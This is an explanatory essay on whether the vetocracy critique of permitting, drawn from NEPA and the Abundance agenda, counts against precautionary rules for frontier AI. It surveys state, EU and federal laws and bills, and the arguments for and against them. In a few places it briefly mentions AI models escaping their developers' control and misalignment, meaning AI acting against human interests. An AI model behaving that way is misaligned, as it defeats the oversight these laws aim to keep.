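# Does the vetocracy critique count against precautionary AI regulation?

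## What is the vetocracy critique?

The vetocracy critique is an explanation of why rich democracies, above all the United States, build so few of the homes, railways and power lines their citizens say they want. Its proponents mainly blame the fact that many people can stop or delay a proposal while hardly anyone has the authority to give it final approval. They consider a lack of money or technology less important. The argument began in political science. In the 2020s, a loose group of journalists, economists and think tanks used it as the basis for the abundance agenda, a programme to increase the supply of housing, energy, infrastructure and science by removing obstacles and making government more effective.

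### Rule by veto

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama coined the word "vetocracy". In an interview quoted in AEI's *How the Vetocracy Paralyzes Progress*, he explains that it means "rule by veto". His fullest account is *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (2013), an essay for the magazine The American Interest, which defines vetocracy as a process by which American checks and balances make "collective decision-making based on electoral majorities extremely difficult". In this literature, a veto point is any stage at which a person or body can stop or delay a decision.

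Fukuyama contrasts the American system with Britain's. The British finance minister presents a budget to the House of Commons, which accepts or rejects it in a single vote, usually within a week or two. An American budget spends months in a string of congressional committees and ends up as the sum of innumerable deals with individual members. This arrangement is old, but Fukuyama thinks it did less damage while the two parties overlapped enough to strike bargains, and became crippling once they polarized and interest groups multiplied.

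Courts matter as much as Congress in Fukuyama's account. In the 1960s and 1970s Congress created a series of new agencies but left much of the enforcement to lawsuits and allowed more people to sue. Fukuyama borrows the legal scholar Robert Kagan's example of the Port of Oakland, which began planning in the 1970s to dredge its harbour for a new class of container ships. The port needed the consent of the Army Corps of Engineers, two federal wildlife agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency and their Californian counterparts. Opponents sued over one plan after another for disposing of the toxic mud. The final plan came in 1994, at many times the original cost.

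He writes that markets often fail to serve ends like clean water and civil rights, and he does not conclude that the regulations should be removed. The problem, in his view, is the legalistic way Americans pursue those ends. Distrust of officials leads to more legal checks on them. They then perform worse, which increases the distrust. The countries he considers better run have stronger executives, and voters can punish them for their decisions at the next election.

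Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, extended the term from legislation to construction. In a column that the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes in *Ezra Klein On Vetocracy*, he argues that the institutions through which Americans build are "biased against action rather than toward it", in city halls as much as in Washington. Unlike a blocked bill, which frustrates a majority of voters, a blocked apartment building frustrates a developer and some future tenants who may not live in the town yet, and it may please most current residents.

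### How approvals multiply

Suppose a project needs *n* approvals, and each reviewer independently approves it with probability *p*. The chance that it gets all *n* approvals is *pⁿ*.

| Approvals needed | *p* = 0.99 | *p* = 0.95 | *p* = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 12% |

None of these reviewers is hostile, and even the strictest approves nine projects in ten. But if projects need approval from all of twenty reviewers that strict, only about one in eight gets through.

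A refusal rarely ends a project. More often the sponsor revises the plan and tries again, which delays the project. Suppose each review takes three months and the chance of passing it, *p*, is 0.9. If the sponsor has to repeat only the review that failed, ten approvals take 33 months on average and twenty take 67. If a refusal sends the sponsor back to the first review, the expected number of reviews needed to get *n* approvals is (*p*⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *p*). Ten approvals then take 56 months on average and twenty take 217, or about eighteen years. In this second case, the first approval adds about one review to the expected total, while the twentieth adds about eight.

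The weakest assumption is that reviewers decide independently. They look at the same project, and a sound one will tend to satisfy most of them, which raises its chance of approval above *pⁿ*. Sponsors can also win over an objector with a concession, so a veto can make a project more expensive without any recorded refusal. The arithmetic also treats every refusal as a loss, although some projects deserve to fail. It is best read as an account of how a system can be obstructive even when each of its checks looks lenient on its own.

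### One permit, step by step

The usual example is the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, or NEPA, which requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they build, fund or approve something. There are three levels of study. Routine actions get a categorical exclusion, which takes days or weeks. If an agency expects no significant effect or is unsure, it writes an environmental assessment. If it expects significant effects, it writes a full environmental impact statement. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA insights* (2026) gives the statutory limits as one year for an assessment and two for a statement, or three in extraordinarily complex cases.

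A full statement goes through these stages:

1. The agency publishes a notice of intent and begins scoping, in which it asks other agencies, local governments and the public which effects and alternatives it ought to study.
2. It publishes a draft, which describes the present state of the place, the expected effects of the project and the possible alternatives.
3. The public comments on the draft.
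4. The agency publishes a final statement that takes account of the comments.
5. It issues a record of decision, in which it approves the project or does not.
6. Opponents may sue, typically on the ground that the study overlooked something.

An 88-mile railway in the Uinta Basin of northeastern Utah went through all six. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that authorizes new lines, prepared an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Restores Agency Deference In NEPA Reviews* (2025). The average is over 1,000 pages, by the Center for Growth and Opportunity's count. The Board approved the line in December 2021. Environmental groups and a Colorado county sued, and in August 2023 a federal appeals court threw out the approval, ruling that the Board had not properly studied the oil drilling and refining that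 the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in May 2025. By then the litigation had lasted about three and a half years, longer than most statements take to write.

*Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) comes from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the National Environmental Policy Act. It reports that the median time from notice to final environmental impact statement was 3.6 years for statements finished in 2019 and 2.2 years for those finished in 2024. Agencies finished 41 percent of the 2024 statements within two years. Of the 1,903 statements since 2010, 118 took a year or less and 15 took between thirteen and fourteen years. These durations include pauses that the applicant or Congress may have caused, and they exclude any work done before the notice.

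The Council adds that about 99 percent of reviews never reach the level of a full statement. That is the main evidence for sceptics such as the Center for Progressive Reform, which holds that environmental review is rarely the primary cause of a project's delay. The figure counts against any claim that NEPA slows everything the government is involved in, but it is less relevant to long transmission lines and railways, since large projects of that kind tend to need a full statement.

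The law itself forbids very little. Finishing a review neither grants nor denies approval, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*, and an agency may approve a damaging project if it has studied the damage properly. Any veto comes from lawsuits over the review and from officials' efforts to write a document that will survive them.

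The recent changes have been in this area. Congress set the two-year deadline in 2023, too late to explain most of the improvement up to 2024. In the Utah case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court held 8–0 that judges owe agencies substantial deference about what a statement should cover. It also held that an agency need not study projects separate in time and place from the one under review (ELR, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, 2025). The Court recognized that a flawed review does not always require a judge to suspend the approval (Perkins Coie, *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision*). The Council on Environmental Quality has repealed its government-wide NEPA regulations. The Interior Department announced a plan to finish impact statements within a month, and E&E News's *Mixed results for Trump's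 fossil energy permitting sprint* reported that the department had completed one of the lighter assessments in 14 days.

The largest change came on 3 December 2026, when President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. According to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), the act cuts the deadline for challenging a review from as much as six years to 150 days, and only people who raised the issue during the comment period and allege direct harm may sue. A court that finds a flaw can now only send the review back for correction while the project proceeds, so the rule in the arithmetic above that sends a sponsor back to the beginning no longer applies.

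Opponents of the act object to the limit on remedies far more than to the deadline. In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a memo against the bill as introduced, Bookbinder (2026) concedes that 150 days is more than enough for anyone who has followed a review to decide whether to sue. He objects that the law is unenforceable if courts have no real remedy. In *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, written for the environmental law group Earthjustice, Sankar (2026) makes the same argument and adds that the danger is greatest when an agency acts in bad faith. They have a point, because the power to halt a project was also what made agencies take the study seriously, and nobody yet knows how carefully they will work without it.

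### The thesis of *Abundance*

Klein and the journalist Derek Thompson turned this line of thought into a political programme in their book *Abundance* (2025). They argue that many of the scarcities Americans complain of are chosen, because laws and habits that an earlier generation adopted for good reasons now keep the country from building and inventing what it needs. Those reasons included filthy rivers and motorways driven through city neighbourhoods. Klein and Thompson write as liberals to other liberals, and ask why places that Democrats govern, California above all, have such severe housing shortages and such slow public works.

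The book runs together three complaints that are worth keeping apart, because they call for different remedies.

One version of the critique is about rules that stop private building. Where a zoning code permits only detached houses on large lots, a developer cannot build apartments, however many people would rent them. Here the government itself blocks construction, and the remedy is the kind of deregulation that libertarians favor.

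Another version of the critique is about procedures that stop the government itself from building. California's voters approved bonds for a high-speed railway in 2008, and no passenger has yet ridden on it. The state wants the railway, but it has had to go through environmental reviews, lawsuits, land purchases and negotiations with every jurisdiction along the route, and also meet the extra goals that legislators often add to public projects (Klein's "everything bagel"). The law professor Nicholas Bagley uses "procedure fetish" for the belief that more such steps make government more legitimate. The book's counterexample is a stretch of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia that collapsed in June 2023. Governor Josh Shapiro used an emergency order to suspend the usual contracting rules, union crews worked around the clock, and the road reopened in twelve days. Government was no smaller, but one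 official had the authority to decide.

The last complaint is about weak public administration. Agencies hire slowly, run on old software and contract out so much of their expertise that they struggle to judge the contractors' work. Repealing a rule doesn't fix this, and a short-staffed office can take a year to process an application it intends to approve. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026), written during the debate over the permitting act, argues that Congress must also authorize and appropriate enough money to restore the agencies' capacity if it wants them to do permitting well.

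So the book asks for fewer obstacles, but a more capable state is also an important part of its argument. Klein and Thompson admire Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 federal programme that funded the development of Covid-19 vaccines and ordered doses before anyone knew whether they would work. They want the government to fund riskier science and help bring new inventions into use. A politician who took up the first complaint and ignored the other two, or who dismissed half the staff of a permitting office in the name of efficiency, would be doing something the book argues against.

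### Weak and strong precaution

Critics of vetoes often attribute them to the precautionary principle, which has at least two versions that work quite differently.

The weak form of the precautionary principle appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. The declaration holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Officials can still weigh costs against benefits, and the declaration does not specify who bears the burden of proof.

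The World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1982, contains a strong form of the precautionary principle. It puts the burden of proof on people who propose an activity that is likely to pose a significant risk to nature. They must show that its benefits outweigh the damage, and the activity should not go ahead where its possible ill effects "are not fully understood". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this condemns every course of action, including inaction. For example, if a government refuses a nuclear power station because nobody fully understands its risks, a coal plant may keep running and killing people. A defender can reply by confining the principle to the gravest harms, but then has to say which harms those are and how likely they must be.

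NEPA fits neither description, since it requires a study and then permits almost anything. The strong form creates vetoes because no complicated project is ever fully understood, so anyone who can keep raising doubts can delay it. The weak form needs a government that can act before the evidence is complete, and a vetocracy can prevent that too. Fukuyama's example is the 2008 financial crisis. He argues that a hard cap on the size of banks would have taken a few pages to write, but Congress never considered one. Instead it passed a law of several hundred pages, and many of the detailed rules were still unwritten years later. He writes that because authority was scattered among regulators, it had been easy to loosen the rules on finance in the late 1990s, but tightening them again after the crash proved much harder.

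## Which AI safety rules are in dispute?

"AI regulation" can mean a law that makes a company post a document on its website or a bill that would stop the company from building its next model. The law might delay a release only until the document is written, while the bill might prevent the release permanently, so an objection that succeeds against one may fail against the other.

The rules discussed here are all precautionary, meaning they require a developer to show or do something about safety before harm has occurred. They apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The table lists the kinds of restraint from weakest to strongest, with one or two clear examples of each, although several of these texts combine more than one kind.

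| Kind of rule | Example | Status, December 2026 | Does a release have to wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan, incident reports | SB 53 (California), RAISE Act (New York) | In force; starts January 2027 | Only for the paperwork |
| Outside audit | SB 315 (Illinois) | Law; audits start in 2028 | No |
| Mandatory testing | EU AI Act | In force | For the company's own tests |
| Power to block | FRONTIER Act, SAFE AI Act | Bill; discussion draft | If officials object; under SAFE, also for federal tests |
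| Licensing | MONITOR Act | Bill | Always, until approval |
| Ban | Sanders's superintelligence bill | Bill, no vote scheduled | Permanently |

Slow officials delay new models only at the licensing end of this scale. If the Californian office that receives incident reports falls a year behind on its reading, companies can still release models as usual, whereas a licensing office that far behind would hold up every new model for a year.

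### Which models count

Lawmakers usually decide which models a rule covers by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, the threshold in California and New York is 10²⁶ operations. Those states impose their heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's threshold for its strictest duties is 10²⁵, a tenth as high, and its AI Office can also designate smaller models that it considers dangerous.

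Few models qualify. As of May 2026, estimates by the research group Epoch AI placed only three above 10²⁶ training operations. The true number is surely higher, because companies publish so little about training. A start-up that builds a legal assistant on another company's model has no obligations under either state law.

The American laws are also limited to catastrophes, which California and New York define as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from causes such as a chemical or biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The European rules add large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

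### Plans and incident reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has applied since January 2026. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it looks for dangerous abilities, what it does when it finds them, and how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model before or when it releases the model. It must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

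In California, each company writes its own safety framework, and the state sets no safety standard. No official has to read the framework, or any changes to it, before a model is released. The attorney general can fine a company for breaking its framework. The company may change the framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act ended up nearly the same. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The legislature's original version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendment removed that ban. From January 2027, developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for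 later ones.

Some people who dislike most regulation support disclosure laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. AEI also published one of the essays on vetocracy quoted earlier.

### The bill California rejected

SB 53 succeeded a much stronger bill, SB 1047, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, and Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of at least $100 million, and expensive modified versions of them. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Companies that rent out large computing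 clusters would have had to check who their customers were. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have thought the bill too burdensome.

Even so, SB 1047 would have let developers judge the risk themselves rather than requiring them to get a licence. The attorney general could have sued them if they judged it badly.

Newsom objected to more than the bill's strictness. He wrote in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller ones became just as dangerous. Other critics, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), feared that a fixed threshold would go out of date and catch routine work as computing became cheaper. After the veto, state legislators shifted their focus from liability to transparency. The newer state bills that CSIS examined omitted the shutdown requirement, but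 the idea returned in Washington in September 2026, when Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, prepared a bill for an AI "kill switch".

### Outside audits

An audit checks whether a company has kept the promises in its published safety plan. Illinois became the first state to require one every year when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The developer must hire an independent third party to examine its compliance with the act. Whistleblower protections and a duty to file basic information with the state begin in January 2027, and the safety framework and audit requirements begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same maximum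 fines as in New York, and only the attorney general can seek them.

These audits happen once a year regardless of when a company releases a model, so no release has to wait for one. But they add cost and give the attorney general evidence, and developers have resisted them more than disclosure. California's legislature added a requirement for an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it, and New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition.

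Lawyers disagree about how much trouble three separate state laws cause. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three are similar enough to amount to a national standard already. Davis Wright Tremaine's view seems closer to the truth for the duties that take effect first, because one safety framework could meet most of the states' requirements. The audit is the main exception, but a developer that commissions one for Illinois can show it to everyone else.

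### Tests before release

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under the act's original timetable, these duties began on 2 August 2025 and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

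The act lets a company evaluate its own model. A voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act, also asks for an outside evaluator, unless the model resembles one already considered safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. Companies objected that this went beyond the act. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the code's work on reducing technical risks, answered that they should not "grade their own homework". A company that signs the code sends the AI Office a report on its model by the time it releases the model, and does not have to wait for a reply.

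The EU's sanctions are much heavier than the American ones. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the ceiling is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also demand tests, and it can block a model by requiring the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. But it has to act on its own initiative, so a developer that hears nothing can release its model.

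An American bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have the government do the testing. Its sponsors are the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would set up a programme in the Department of Energy and require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to it before putting them on the market. Anyone who released a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day, according to the software company ObjectSecurity. Both this bill and the European act are called mandatory testing, but the bill could cause much more delay because the wait would depend on the government's speed as well as the developer's.

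### Power to block

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but by early December 2026 it had three detailed proposals for one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government stop dangerous ones. None would preempt (override) stronger state laws.

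Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the cosponsors. It was meant to replace a patchwork of rules with uniform national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An earlier draft would have suspended state laws on model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

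Under FRONTIER, much of the checking would fall to "independent verification organizations", private bodies that examine the developers. In the earlier draft, they monitored the largest companies continuously and reported at least twice a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates advanced models. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. Smaller developers had lighter duties under that draft, such as publishing a report with each release. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of the draft, argues for private verifiers because adequate tests do not exist yet and someone has to invent them quickly. The revised bill is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

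The SAFE AI Act goes much further. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline in November and then a discussion draft, which is open for comment but has not yet been introduced as a bill. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Jacobs promises civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

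That emergency power would be available almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. An emergency order applies to one model, after an official has found a reason to issue it, whereas the testing requirement applies to every model the act covers. If there were too few evaluators, harmless models would have to wait for testing along with dangerous ones. In that respect SAFE comes close to licensing, although its sponsors do not call it that.

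Some in the industry want weaker rules. A draft bill that the AI developer Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under existing law.

### Licensing

Under a licensing rule, a developer needs approval before releasing a model. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, and it would impose this requirement on all advanced models. Independent verification organizations would again do the testing. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff had praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies and said that only legislation could make every company accept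 them.

Licensing is an old idea in this field, and OpenAI publicly advocated it for powerful models in 2023. Of the disputed rules, it most resembles a building permit. Every model, safe or dangerous, is forbidden until approved, so the people who issue approvals determine how long a safe model has to wait. If approval were required only for release, a company could still train a model and use it internally, but SAFE's tests would not leave it that freedom.

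### Limits on growth, and bans

The SAFE AI Act would also give CAISI a power that no earlier federal bill included. CAISI could make companies specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to developing frontier models, and could require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as enough authority to ban AI research done without human involvement. With this power, CAISI could order something close to a pause and later relax it without a new act of Congress.

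Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly everything. In *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in mid-September that the Sanders bill, Kennedy's bill and a safety bill from Hawley all lacked a timetable for a vote. Under a ban, developers cannot win approval by passing a test or persuading an official. A ban is more like a zoning code that permits only detached houses than an environmental review, because the legislature decides once and later disputes are mainly about what the ban covers. Those disputes could be hard to settle for superintelligence, because developers improve their models gradually and there is no agreed measure of where superintelligence begins.

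### The White House position

President Trump's administration prefers voluntary agreements with AI companies to binding laws. In December 2025 it set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 it asked Congress for a light national law that would preempt state laws. It became less confident in voluntary measures in April, after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. The president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said officials were considering an order allowing the release of such models only "after they've been proven safe". The order issued in June only invited companies to give the government early access.

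On 29 September Trump signed an accord with six companies: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. At the signing, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Standards for controlling models and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

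On paper, the administration asks for roughly what Illinois will require, sooner and without the fines, but in practice it has been stricter. On 12 June it used export controls to bar people who are not US citizens from Mythos and a related model, Fable, which it could do without an AI statute. Hashim and colleagues write that Schiff's licensing bill would in effect formalize how the administration already operates. If they are right, developers already face something like a licence, but no act of Congress specifies what they must show about a model or how long officials may take to decide.

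Safety groups object to the voluntary part. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and no preemption of stronger state laws. None of the bills before Congress is likely to deliver this in its present form. They all lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control, and Trump will still be able to veto whatever it passes.

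## Why do some people think the critique argues against AI regulation?

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, makes the most direct attempt to extend the critique to AI in *From Paralysis to Progress*, written in 2025 while Congress was debating a moratorium on state AI laws. He wants legislators to adopt a "strong presumption of procedure-induced paralysis", meaning they should expect audits, reports and oversight bodies to together slow AI development to a crawl, even if each looks prudent alone, much as multiple building approvals slow construction. His examples are the audits in New York's RAISE Act, the reporting duties in Colorado's AI Act and a Vermont proposal for a new state body to oversee AI.

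The case depends on Frazier's general reasoning about procedure, because its examples are now weak. New York dropped the audits before it finalized RAISE. Colorado's act concerns discrimination by AI systems that help decide things like jobs and loans, not frontier safety. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit against the act by the AI developer xAI.

### From zoning hearings to AI audits

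Frazier first looks at who uses procedures. Homeowners fill a zoning hearing, while the families who would live in the new apartments are scattered and rarely attend, and many don't yet know they have a stake. The people who would gain from a better AI model are just as scattered.

But the AI laws now in force have no equivalent of the hearing and give neighbours and rival companies no chance to object before a release. Developers are the best-organized group in this field, and their resistance has helped weaken the rules.

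He also argues that agencies often lack the people and money to run the procedures legislatures give them. A later essay, Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, recounts how California's privacy agency missed its deadlines for writing rules and a court then postponed their enforcement. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, raised a similar doubt about a 2026 plan for the federal government to review frontier models for up to 90 days before release. He pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, as reported in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). At that rate, an office that took the full 90 days would have about six models under review at any time.

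Such a backlog matters mainly under licensing, and it is also a reason to hire more staff. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid overregulating AI in the short term but build the capacity to regulate it competently if needed. Frazier suggests "sunrise clauses", which would keep a law from taking effect until the responsible agency had shown that it could enforce it. That would prevent a repeat of the Californian muddle, though opponents could then block the law indefinitely by underfunding the agency.

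Even a procedure that works as planned can use up the resources meant for its goal. Experts who spend three years on an environmental impact statement can't spend that time on the green infrastructure it covers. In *How Applying Abundance Thinking to AI Could Help Humanity Flourish*, Frazier (2025) imagines a chip shortage in 2029. Congress appropriates more than $750 billion for new factories, but each project needs unanimous approval from a board drawn from five agencies, and by 2031 only $50 billion has been allocated.

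The comparison works better for paperwork than for testing. A test that reveals that a model can help make a weapon is part of making the model safe, whereas an impact statement doesn't build any part of a railway. A careful developer would run many such tests anyway. Writing a long safety framework mainly to satisfy the attorney general's lawyers is closer to what Frazier has in mind, especially if it takes up the time of the few employees who understand the risks.

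Frazier's last worry is that delay, legal cost and an unpredictable result will discourage people from starting at all. He expects start-ups and public-interest projects to give up, move or sell themselves to larger companies. As evidence on cost, he says that complying with the European Union's data protection law cost Fortune 500 companies around $16 million and medium-sized businesses $3 million. Those amounts would be 0.16 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 3 percent for one with $100 million.

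Legislators have mostly answered this by exempting small companies from the heaviest duties, as California and New York do. Representative Scott Franklin defended the FRONTIER Act by saying that it concentrates on a "handful of companies", Ripon Advance reported. The Carnegie Endowment paper likewise proposes regulating large developers as organizations instead of regulating every model above a threshold. A company that can pay for a frontier training run can also pay for a safety report. However, exemptions don't make approval more predictable for the companies that still need it, and an investor may care more about predictability than about the cost of compliance.

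### Outcomes instead of procedures

Frazier supports some regulation and says he isn't proposing a "laissez-faire free-for-all". He wants legislators to define measurable outcomes, such as a level of safety, and let developers decide how to reach them. A federal baseline would preempt conflicting state laws, and sunset clauses would make rules expire unless legislators renewed them.

One of his examples is the rule that a trucker who stops by the road must put out warning triangles. A driverless truck has nobody to put them out. If the rule only required a stopped truck to be visible, the manufacturer could fit lights.

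Officials can count collisions with parked trucks, but they can't wait for a series of AI catastrophes to find out which developers are meeting the standard, so they would need a standard for risk. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act came close to one, since both would have banned unreasonably risky releases, but neither ban became law. The disclosure procedures did become law, which suggests that the industry and governors resist outcome standards more than the paperwork Frazier objects to.

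State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 145, according to The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026). Although only a few of these laws concern frontier safety, preempting state laws with a single national rule would spare developers some duplicated work. But the moratorium that prompted Frazier's essay would have suspended state laws without putting federal safety duties in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a larger bill.

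In 2026, after the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model, Frazier put more weight on safeguards. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, proposed voluntary government testing two or three weeks before release. A week later, Frazier (2026), in *The End of the AI Binary*, argued that any mandatory vetting would need an act of Congress, with sunset clauses and regular reviews, and called for much more federal testing capacity. He denied that such safeguards were "a brake on progress". He and Rozenshtein then judged the voluntary review worth the delays, and warned that its opponents made panicked regulation after a disaster more likely. Evidence of danger can therefore overcome his presumption of paralysis.

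### What regulators want

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) doubts that officials would pursue safety. His argument draws on public choice theory, which assumes that officials, like buyers and sellers, respond to their own incentives. Most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall outside any one country and after the next election, so a government has little reason to prevent it. It also has strong reasons to build weapons and do favours for organized groups. Tabarrok therefore expects it to restrain civilian AI while speeding up military AI, just as governments restricted nuclear power while stockpiling nuclear bombs.

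He adds that even very successful advocacy can turn out badly. The environmental movement of the 1970s won some of the most powerful regulatory laws ever passed, and one of them, NEPA, now obstructs solar farms and high-speed rail. He thinks safety advocates who want permits for AI models should not expect to do better.

A reader, cousin_it, objected that companies are at least as short-sighted as governments. Tabarrok replied that the price of an asset includes its future earnings. A farmer about to retire still looks after the soil, because ruining it would lower the price of the farm. This reasoning holds when the owner bears the whole loss, but the owners of an AI company would bear only part of it. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the shareholders can lose only what the company is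 worth, so their expected loss is $5 billion. They have a financial reason to care about only one twentieth of the expected damage. Tabarrok accepts that private incentives are flawed, but argues that someone must still show that government would improve them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, answered that advocates of regulation know it often misfires but support it because they expect to fare worse without it. This doesn't answer Tabarrok's claim that regulation could increase the danger. More usefully, Kokotajlo also suggested requiring developers to tell the public what their internal systems can do, a rule that would give officials few favours to hand out. Another AI researcher, Richard Ngo, complained that safety advocates had written little about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. A disclosure rule is less vulnerable to capture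 than licensing is, because an official who can refuse a licence has something valuable to trade.

Tabarrok was too pessimistic when he wrote in 2024 that no government would regulate misalignment, meaning AI that acts on its own against human interests. The next year, California passed a law that covers models escaping their developers' control.

### Against permission

Chilson often writes with Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Thierer told a House subcommittee in 2025 that American innovators were being squeezed between European regulation and a "Sacramento Effect" of state mandates (Thierer, in *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*). He prefers the way the United States has usually governed computing, which he calls "ex-post and responsive" in an article reposted by the advocacy group Encode. Under this approach, the government lets companies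 release products and penalizes them if harm follows.

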